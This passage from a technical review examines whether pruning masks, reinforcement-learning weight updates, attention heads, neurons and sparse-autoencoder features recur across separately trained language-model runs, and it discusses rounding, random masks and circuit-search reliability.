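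The tickets nearly matched the dense network's 77.1% accuracy. At initialisation, the ticket had no more near-codes overall than the random mask, but had more at the sites where codes eventually formed. Removing a weight changes a neuron's effective weights on many inputs at once, so the mask itself helps create these near-codes. When Bebchuk and Shavit redrew the weights, the mask lost part of its advantage. They conclude that a ticket preserves a set of promising starting points for features, and that the mask produces them only in combination with particular weights.

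Retraining also moved features between neurons. A code for the same clause often reappeared on a different neuron, even though the ticket started from the dense network's own initial weights. In one run, a code moved off a neuron that would otherwise have carried four codes. Recovery was consistently higher when a code could reappear on any neuron than when it had to reappear on the same one, but the looser test is also easier to pass by chance.

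Such moves would limit how well neuron matching can align masks between runs. Matching reorders whole neurons, each with all its codes, but here one code can leave a neuron while the others stay. Two runs could then learn the same features but group them into neurons differently, and no one-to-one matching of neurons would align their masks. This might partly explain why permuted masks recovered only some of the lost accuracy in ResNets, but nobody has tested that, and these codes are specific to a small logical task.

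## Runs that start from the same pretrained language model

Two runs that fine-tune the same pretrained model start with their neurons in the same order, so an experimenter can compare their masks, or move a mask from one run to the other, without matching neurons first. However, the masks may be similar because of the pretrained model rather than anything the runs learned.

The word "subnetwork" also has two meanings in this literature. In older studies, it means the weights that remain after pruning sets the others to zero. In recent studies of reinforcement learning, it means the weights that training changed, while the others keep their pretrained values. Freezing 99% of a model's weights preserves everything it learned in pretraining, whereas setting them to zero erases nearly all of it. Far more subnetworks of the second kind could therefore work.

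### Lottery tickets in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In 2020, two groups looked for winning tickets in it. One group pruned it by magnitude, reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values, and found masks that kept full accuracy at 40% to 90% sparsity, depending on the task. The group did not need to rewind the weights to a later step. These sparsities depend partly on how full accuracy is defined. A stricter criterion lowered the figure for one question-answering task from 70% to 40%.

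Most of these masks did not transfer to other tasks, even though the runs shared a starting model. The exception was a mask found on the pretraining task, which at 70% sparsity kept its accuracy on the other tasks. Liu, Meng and colleagues found in *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* that magnitude pruning succeeds because it preserves BERT's performance on the pretraining task, and that this performance correlates with how well the pruned model transfers. This may explain the exception. If so, a transferable mask mostly preserves the pretrained model's general ability and need not contain anything specific to the new task.

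In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky pruned BERT using nine language tasks and five random seeds. The seeds changed the initial weights of BERT's task-specific layer, according to an article of the same name in The Gradient. Even this small difference between runs changed which subnetworks were best, so starting from the same pretrained model did not lead pruning to a single mask. With structured pruning, even the worst subnetworks they could construct remained highly trainable, so training did not require a particular mask.

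### The weights that reinforcement learning changes

Many developers now finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after such training, covering seven algorithms in total. They reported that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, changed 85% to 94%.

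The changed weights were spread over almost every matrix in the network, and only the normalisation layers barely changed. The number of weights that changed depended more on the training data than on the algorithm. Supervised training on selected answers from the model itself changed about 9% of the weights. DPO, an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed more than 92% when those answers were unlike the model's own.

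Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether separate runs change the same weights. In the table, overlap is the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. The overlap expected by chance is the fraction of all weights that the other run changed. PRIME is an algorithm that trains on answers the model writes during the run.

| What differed between runs A and B | Weights changed in A and B | Overlap as a share of A (chance) | Overlap as a share of B (chance) |
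|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm (A used DPO, B used PRIME) | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

For the two seeds, these figures give a Jaccard overlap of about 0.43, compared with 0.22 by chance. When seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was about 0.27, compared with 0.09 by chance. The second overlap is about three times chance and the first about twice, but the two comparisons used different starting models, so they do not show that changing more conditions makes runs more alike.

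All these overlaps are well above chance, unlike those between most masks from independent runs. But they are far from complete, since about 40% of the weights that changed with one seed stayed the same with the other. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable subnetwork.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained the starting model on the same data, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. At each step they replaced the gradient ∇L(θ) with m ⊙ ∇L(θ), where the mask *m* is 1 for those weights and 0 for the rest. With DPO, the average test score was 41.9, up from 40.3 in the first run. With PRIME, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, up from 69.8%.

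The retrained models also had nearly the same weights as the fully trained ones. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0% of the weights matched after DPO and 90.5% after PRIME, and at 10⁻⁴ all of them matched.

These percentages make the match look closer than it is, because the frozen weights agree almost by construction. If the DPO mask froze about 81% of the weights, the share that stayed unchanged in a published DPO model of the same family, then roughly a third of the trainable weights ended at different values. The perfect match at 10⁻⁴ is also hard to interpret without knowing how many weights changed by that much during training.

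This experiment used each mask to repeat the run that produced it, so it did not test reuse in a different run. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that part of a mask from an algorithm that needs little computation, such as DPO, could save computation in one that needs more. To test this, an experimenter would have to use the first run's mask in a second run and compare the result with that from a random mask of the same density.

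### How rounding hides small changes

Whether a weight counts as changed depends on the format that stores it. Language models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between values are wider for larger numbers. A stored weight changes only when the exact value moves more than halfway to a neighbouring value. The table shows how many steps of 0.000003, a size typical of reinforcement learning, it takes to change a stored weight if every step goes in the same direction and the exact value starts out equal to the stored one.

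| Size of the weight | Gap to the next bfloat16 value | Steps before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 82 |

Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. Small steps add up in this copy until they change the bfloat16 value. If the software stores only bfloat16 weights, steps too small to change them are lost.

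Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models with up to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change. They call updates that disappear in rounding "absorbed".

Their explanation depends on Adam, the usual optimiser, which scales each weight's step to roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A single step is visible only if it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight's size. At a learning rate of 0.000003, only weights below about 0.0008 are likely to change in one step, and between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models were larger than that. Raising the learning rate would make more changes visible, but rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. Miahi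 and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses FP32 throughout.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared number formats in a model with 30 billion weights. Each update changed 99.5% of the weights in FP32 but only 0.61% in bfloat16. It changed 2.4% in FP16, which has finer steps than bfloat16, and 0.07% in FP8, which has coarser ones. In models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, each update left at least 98% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged.

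These figures describe single updates, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start and end of whole runs, during which many small steps can add up. Their figures still depend heavily on how far a weight must move to count as changed. With their threshold of 10⁻⁵, 19% of the weights changed in one model and 4% in another. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the figures for the same two models were 48% and 28%.

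Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, criticised fixed thresholds because they count a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged, although bfloat16 easily separates the two values. They instead used a relative threshold, which counts a weight as changed exactly when its stored bfloat16 value differs. By this measure, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights in the published models they examined. When they raised the learning rate in a run of their own, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

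Rounding can also make two runs overlap, because both start with the same large and small weights. As an invented example, suppose that after rounding, each run changes 70% of the smaller half of the weights and 10% of the larger half, chosen at random within each half. Each run then changes 40% of all weights. Both runs change 49% of the smaller half and 1% of the larger half, which is 25% of all weights. The two runs therefore share 62.5% of their changed weights, compared with 40% for uniformly random masks. This is close to the overlap between Mukherjee and colleagues' two seeds, even though only a weight's size affects its chance of changing in the example. A chance baseline should therefore take weight sizes into account.

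### A footprint of the pretrained model

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding reveals the pattern but does not create it. They compared five published models that were trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. In the thirteenth block of layers, the average Jaccard overlap between two models' changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. For the query matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. If the models changed equal numbers of weights in that matrix, then on average about 73% of the weights changed in one model were also changed in another, compared with 60% by chance. The excess over chance is consistent across matrices but fairly small.

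The changed weights also formed stripes. In the query, key and value matrices, some whole rows changed more often than others, and in the output matrix some whole columns did. The stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed. Rounding alone does not explain them, unless the small weights happen to lie in the same rows and columns.

Zhu and colleagues propose a three-part explanation. First, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers changes its output probabilities only slightly at each step. If this change, measured as a KL divergence, is at most *K*, then the change Δ in the weights satisfies approximately

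‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

where μ is the smallest sensitivity of the outputs in the directions in which the weights move. Second, this limits the size of a step but not its position, and the pretrained weights steer the step towards directions that disturb the model least. Third, bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, which leaves the rest looking like a sparse set.

To support the second part, they identified each matrix's "principal" weights by rebuilding the matrix from its few strongest patterns and taking the largest entries of the result. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. For principal weights, the difference from chance was clearer when they left out those that were also small. However, the remaining principal weights are larger on average, and rounding hides more of the changes to large weights, so this comparison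 does not fully separate the effect of the model's geometry from that of rounding.

#### Rotating the weights

In their most direct test, Zhu and colleagues rewrote parts of a model with 4 billion weights without changing its outputs. They used the symmetry described earlier, in which rotating an attention head's value and output matrices together leaves the head's output the same. They rotated these matrices in two layers and also reordered the heads in one of them. They then trained the rewritten model and compared the weights that changed with those that changed in a run on the original. The overlap fell to chance in the two rewritten layers and stayed high in all the others.

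The recurring positions therefore depend on how the pretrained model's computation is distributed across individual weights. Two models can compute the same function without sharing a set of recurring positions. This is consistent with the finding that masks fail when transferred between independent runs without permutation, since those runs arrive at different arrangements of weights even when no rotation is applied.

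Zhu and colleagues go further and take the result as causal evidence that the model's geometry steers training. The experiment supports this less firmly, because reordering the heads would move the changes to other positions and reduce the overlap even if training changed exactly the same heads in both models. A stronger test would map the changes back to the original head order before comparing them.

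#### Choosing the weights in advance

Zhu and colleagues also tried to predict which weights would be useful from the pretrained model alone, without a mask from an earlier run. They trained those weights and froze the others. The table gives the average score, in per cent, on four mathematics tests after 320 and 500 steps.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | 320 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
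| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Not principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random, with the same layer densities | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The mask that combined small and non-principal weights outperformed a random mask with the same layer densities by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. The mask of principal weights, which reinforcement learning tends not to update, did worst but still came within four points of full training. The choice of weights therefore made some difference, but a random mask achieved most of the performance of the best masks.

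### Shared positions with different changes

Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared published models that had been trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Two of them, trained from a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, changed 14.3% and 23.3% of the weights. The weights changed in both models made up 11.5% of the total, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance. However, the two models moved nearly half of these shared weights in opposite directions, about as many as chance would produce. Within each layer, the two sets of changes were almost at right angles.

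These two models averaged 89.1% accuracy on school mathematics problems, but averaging their weights produced a model that scored 82.4%. Weight averaging improved a pair of supervised models from 86.5% to 94.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that separate reinforcement learning runs find different "shortcuts" for the same task.

Directions agreed much better in another pair, a mathematics model and a coding model with 1.5 billion weights each. They shared 18.5% of all weights, and only about a tenth of these had moved in opposite directions. Averaging still lowered the score on one coding test to 15.2%, from 36.6% for the coding model alone. A large overlap with mostly matching directions was therefore not enough to make the changes compatible.

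A mask records only positions, omitting the direction and size of each change. Pruning masks have a similar limit, since those from independently trained networks work far better on new weights when the experimenter also copies the trained signs.

### Random masks and the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether reinforcement learning depends on one special set of weights. If it did, training a random set should fail. They drew a random mask, kept it fixed and trained only the weights it selected. They did this in three small language models, two with 0.5 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion. The tasks were solving mathematics problems and sorting names alphabetically, and the answers were checked automatically.

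Adewuyi and colleagues drew 20 different masks that each contained 1% of the weights. Nearly all of them matched or beat full training. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, which is what chance predicts at this density. The researchers conclude that a pretrained model contains very many sparse subnetworks that reinforcement learning can use, and that a large enough random draw will find one. They call this the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis.

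Across five masks at each density, performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights, dropped sharply at 0.01%, and collapsed below that. Random masks also made training break down more often, but at a density of 1% they still worked better than training the same number of weights in only the first or last layer.

Their explanation starts from the small steps that Zhu and colleagues describe. If only a few directions in weight space noticeably affect the model's outputs, and each direction involves many weights, then training almost any random set of weights can produce the necessary change. They estimated from the gradients in one 0.5-billion-weight model that about 44 directions matter. But performance in models of this size was already falling with about 49,000 trainable weights, more than a thousand times the number of directions, so the theory explains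 why many masks can work but does not predict how small a mask can be.

### Recurrence does not imply necessity

A weight can change in every run even if training could succeed without changing it. Suppose a model computes (w₁ + 10w₂)x, both weights start at 0, and the correct function is 1.01x. Gradient descent moves w₂ ten times as far as w₁, so every run ends with w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 0.1. If we count only changes larger than 0.05, w₂ is the only changed weight in each run, and the overlap between runs is 100%. But if we freeze w₂ at 0, training can still reach the correct function by moving w₁ to 1.01.

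In this example, w₁ has to move about ten times as far as w₂ did. The weights in a sparse mask may also have to move farther in real models. Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for full training and 0.0001 for the 1% masks, and raised it further for sparser ones. The learning rate may also help explain why their random masks matched full training while Zhu and colleagues' random mask fell about two points short, even though it included 74% of the weights. But the two experiments also differed in their models and tests.

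The random masks are strong evidence that training doesn't need a particular recurring set of weights. Suppose ordinary runs from a model tend to change the same 20% of its weights. A random mask that leaves 1% of the model's weights trainable freezes about 99% of that set, and training still works. However, about a fifth of the trainable weights still belong to the set. A cleaner test would freeze the whole set and train the remaining weights with an adjusted learning rate. Zhu and colleagues came close to this when they trained only the principal weights, although ordinary training changes some of those too.

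Retraining the changed weights, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, shows only that those weights are sufficient to produce the new behaviour. Many other sets of weights are also sufficient, even if a recurring mask can predict where the next run from the same model will make visible changes. The same caution would apply to any recurring set of weights that safety fine-tuning changes.

The evidence on random masks comes from models with at most 1.5 billion weights and fairly short runs of 100 to 150 steps. The overlap results come mostly from models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights, which is still small for a language model in 2026. Adewuyi and colleagues expect random masks to work in larger models too, because these have more weights to spare, but they also expect that longer and more varied tasks could require a larger share of them. The smallest workable mask may therefore be quite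 different for the models and tasks that developers now care about most.

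## Comparing circuits across training seeds

Pruning experiments test whether one run's mask helps another run train, but not whether the two trained networks work the same way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the second question by looking inside trained networks for features (properties of the input that a network's internal activity represents) and circuits (small sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation). The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. Tests on networks that differ only in seed give mixed results, largely because researchers define "the same" differently.

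### Four kinds of agreement

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguished four kinds of universality, each a matter of degree:

| Kind | What two networks have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Their outputs for the same inputs |
| Algorithmic | The steps that lead from input to output |
| Representational | The information in their internal activity |
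| Implementation | Individual components with the same specialised job |

A mask specifies individual components, so it sets a stricter standard than agreement in implementation (the last row). Two networks agree in implementation if, for example, each has a neuron that responds to French text, wherever that neuron sits. An unpermuted mask fits both networks only if the two French neurons have the same number in the layer and take their main inputs from neurons whose numbers also match. A permuted mask doesn't require the numbers to match, but it still assumes that each neuron has a single counterpart with similar connections. Two networks may therefore still agree in outputs, algorithm or representation when a mask fails to transfer between them.

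### Small networks that learn arithmetic

On small mathematical tasks, researchers can work out a network's whole algorithm and compare it between seeds. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of a group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, *a* and *b*, and must output the single reordering *ab* that has the same effect as both together.

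The networks turned each element *g* into a matrix ρ(g), with the property that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). They then scored every possible answer *c* by

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes *c* and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c = ab, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity.

The hours on a clock also form a group, and their matrices are rotations by 30 degrees per hour. For 8 + 6, the answer 2 gives a total rotation of 240 + 180 − 60 = 360 degrees and a score of 2cos(360°) = 2. The answer 3 gives 330 degrees and a lower score of about 1.73.

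Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and each one gives a separate circuit. A network can use any combination of these circuits. In one network trained on the 120 reorderings, two of the six non-trivial representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the rest of the scores, the test loss fell by 70%.

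All the networks used this algorithm, but they differed considerably in which representations they used. The number of representations and the order in which they appeared during training also depended on the seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality, in which networks follow common principles, but not strong universality, in which the same circuits arise every time. The neurons in their main network formed separate clusters, one for each representation. If two networks use different representations, their neurons have no true counterparts for a matching algorithm to pair, so no reordering of the neurons will make one network's mask fit the other.

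Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found more than one algorithm for an even simpler task, adding two numbers modulo 59. Their networks usually placed the numbers around circles and then used one of two methods:

- The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The score for an answer *c* is cos(w(a + b − c)), where *w* is the angle between successive numbers.
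- The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and determines which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the second formula makes Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. One Pizza network had 32.8% accuracy when the researchers kept a single circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

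The network's design strongly affected which algorithm it learned. A transformer with ordinary attention learned Clock, while one with its attention fixed to a constant learned Pizza. But Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the training settings or the initial weights can also switch a network to a different algorithm, and that some networks run several imperfect versions side by side. They conjecture that the main circles begin as lottery tickets in the initial weights. If so, a new seed would give a network different circles, much as it gives Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks different early features.

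*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later described Clock and Pizza networks as both carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4. In the networks, each cluster of neurons supplies something like one remainder, and several clusters together identify the answer. A neuron with frequency 15, for instance, responds about once every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so if it responds strongly to some number, it also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below.

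So two of these networks can share an abstract algorithm but differ in how they combine their inputs and which frequencies they use. A mask depends on these lower-level details, which vary between networks.

### Individual neurons in language models

Language models trained from different seeds produce different outputs, which limits how similar their circuits can be. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The predictions first became more alike as the models learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply when the models started to use context. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Predictions were most similar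 across seeds for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the start.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that recur in such models. They used five seeds of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium, and recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron *i* in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, in any layer. They then subtracted a baseline:

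excess correlationᵢ = average over the other models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ).

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron *j* of the other model, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation after a random rotation has mixed the neurons in each layer of that model. This baseline shows how strongly neurons would correlate if individual neurons had no special significance.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is a matter of choice. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had good matches in all the others, so the universal neurons are a fairly stable group.

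Gurnee and colleagues could usually say what these neurons do. Some respond to one letter of the alphabet, some to the position of a token in the text, and one to medical writing. Most are inactive on most inputs and respond strongly to a few. They also tend to have large weights, so magnitude pruning should keep more of their connections than those of other neurons. A permuted mask might therefore work best for these neurons, but there are too few of them to make the whole mask fit.

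A neuron can score low even if the other model has the same function, because two or three neurons there may share it, and then none of them correlates strongly with the original. Neurons are also often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be more likely to have a single meaning, and the rare, strong responses of these neurons fit that expectation. The other neurons usually lack such strong responses, and their values before the activation function follow a bell curve.

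Neuron matching pairs whole neurons across runs. But two runs may group the same concepts into neurons differently, much as codes moved between neurons when Bebchuk and Shavit retrained their tickets. Matching whole neurons could then match only some of the concepts correctly.

### Attention heads

Many published circuits for language models consist of attention heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same heads appear after retraining. It covers 26 configurations of GPT-like models with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. The smaller models were trained both with and without the layers of ordinary neurons that usually sit between attention layers. The team trained 50 seeds of each configuration with up to eight layers, and five seeds of each 12-layer configuration, which is the size of GPT-2 small.

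Each head's score measures how similar its attention pattern is to those of heads in other seeds. The pattern is how much attention the head gives from each token to every other token on a fixed set of prompts. It is compared with the pattern of every head in the same layer of another seed, and the highest cosine similarity is averaged over seeds. The order of the heads does not affect the score.

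In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The deeper models showed this dip in their middle layers, and it was larger in models with more layers. Heads in the middle layers were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer. Even when the researchers allowed matches from any layer, heads mostly matched others at the same depth, though less strictly in the middle of the network. Unstable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions in later layers than in early ones, but the correlations were small and noisy.

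Even unrelated heads get positive similarity scores, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of a head's behaviour recurs. The first token can attend only to itself, which makes part of the attention pattern identical in every head. If every token attends to the first token in one head and to itself in another, the cosine similarity of the two heads on a prompt of *n* tokens is 1/n, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and some of that fall may occur because this baseline similarity shrinks. Several heads in one network can also match the same head in another, so a high average does not establish a one-to-one correspondence.

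Layers with larger query weights were less stable, so the team retrained their models with AdamW, which adds weight decay to the Adam optimiser. Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without ordinary neurons, but only slightly in shallow models that had them. How well the models predicted text barely changed. Weight decay may not make masks easier to transfer between runs, however. According to Jacobs and colleagues, AdamW makes weights more equal in size, which gives magnitude pruning less information for choosing which weights to remove. The setting that makes heads recur across seeds could therefore make masks less informative.

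The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads that feed into it. Bali and colleagues suggest that this explains how models with different heads produce similar text. However, they measured the stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs and ignores rotations, and they measured the heads with a different score. The two scores have different scales and chance levels, so the size of the gap between them means little.

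### Features that agree after a rotation

Even if the residual stream carries similar information in every seed, it may encode that information along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this in nine seeds of Pythia-70M and in a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one seed failed on the others, and in most layers it reconstructed their activity less accurately than a constant guess would.

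McCann then computed the single rotation that best aligned the two models' activity on one batch of text. With that rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other Pythia models. The rotation looked random on several statistical tests. He concluded that independently trained transformers compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

The reconstruction figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the autoencoder in the tiny transformer also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the right mean and covariance. A rotation could therefore restore reconstruction by lining up the directions in which activity varies most, whatever the features mean. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44,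 a real improvement that still leaves much of the features' behaviour unmatched.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, compared their dictionaries without rotating them, and found that the best-matching features had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. If the coordinates were randomly rotated, the best matches among about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions should be below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random values and their dictionaries changed little in training, in which case the high similarity would not be evidence about the language models.

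In one set of runs with the tiny transformer, all five seeds shared the same frozen input and output weights, and the trained networks behaved almost identically. McCann aligned their weights as well as he could, then used the first network to predict how much removing each of ten components would damage the others. The predictions correlated with the measured damage at 0.52 to 0.69, so a component's importance in one network was only a moderate guide to its importance in another, despite their nearly identical behaviour.

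Even an exact rotation would not help transfer a mask between runs, because rotating sparse weights makes their zero entries nonzero, as in the earlier attention head example.

Dictionaries of features also vary with the seed used to train the autoencoder, even when the language model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same model. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results than the newer type that most researchers preferred. Paulo and Belrose advise treating these features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than as a list of what the model uses.

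The features that recur seem to be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and to predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details, but groups of them covered the same low-dimensional subspaces from seed to seed. For example, many pairs of directions can describe the same plane, and autoencoders with different seeds learn different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with known features.

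### Perfect accuracy with circuits of different sizes

Dictionary features are approximations, but in small enough networks a researcher can test every possible set of components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in hidden units. Each network had six hidden units and tracked whether the number of ones in its input so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate.

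Their method, an interchange intervention, copies the activity of some hidden units from a network reading one input into the same network reading another. Suppose one copy of the network has read 110, which contains an even number of ones, and a second copy has read 100, which contains an odd number. The experimenter copies the activity of the chosen units from the second copy into the first, then feeds the first 010. If those units encode whether the number of ones is odd or even, the first copy should answer "even", as if it had read 100010, instead of "odd", the answer for 110010.

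The researchers computed the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of three-digit strings. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, ten networks had two-unit circuits, nineteen had three-unit circuits, and one had a four-unit circuit. The networks had identical accuracy on the same task, but their circuits differed in size and so could not all consist of the same units.

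They ran the same kind of test on five language models that have the architecture of GPT-2 small and differ only in training seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. At the 90% threshold, each model needed two heads, and exactly one pair from its 144 heads was enough. At 95%, some seeds needed two heads and others three. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads at 90%, but its training differed in more than the seed.

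At the 90% threshold, the language models agreed better than the tiny recurrent networks did. Even when the number of heads is equal, the heads may have different positions or work in different ways.

Some differences in circuit size may reflect only slight differences in success rate. If the best pair of heads succeeds 94.9% of the time in one model and 95.1% in another, the first model needs a larger circuit to reach a 95% threshold. He et al. call such jumps in size cliffs and found them within single training runs. In one language model, the circuit size at 95% went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. Testing on a small sample of prompts adds further error. When the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, a test on 100 prompts wrongly passed at least one set 38% of the time, and a test on 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time.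 A comparison between seeds should therefore report success rates as well as circuit sizes.

### Differences that come from the search

Larger models have too many possible circuits to test them all, so researchers use search methods that can return different circuits from the same network. If two seeds appear to have different circuits, the difference may come from the search. Suppose two networks have identical circuits of 100 connections, and each search finds a random 70 of them. The two results will share about 49 connections, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.54 instead of 1.

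*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) for clear evidence of this problem. Méloux's team found that EAP-IG, a common method that scores each connection by its estimated effect on the output, returns markedly different circuits when the prompts are paraphrased.

Anani and colleagues propose a remedy that works with any search method. They run the search on many random subsamples of the examples (1,000 in their experiments) and keep only the components selected nearly every time. For image classifiers, each subsample dropped about 60% of the images, and a component had to appear in more than 95% of the searches. These settings guarantee, with high confidence, that a kept component would still be kept if any one image were added, removed or replaced. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 13% of the connections,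 compared with 30% for the ordinary one, at the same accuracy.

Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits for ImageNet classes are 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the test for a crocodile circuit uses only pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. Their method makes the search for circuits more reliable, which any comparison between seeds needs. But the certificate applies to one fixed network, so a circuit that is stable in that network may still be absent from one trained with another seed.

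How much the search matters varies with the task and the level of detail:

- *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated one search with three seeds and different examples. The resulting circuits had Jaccard overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0.
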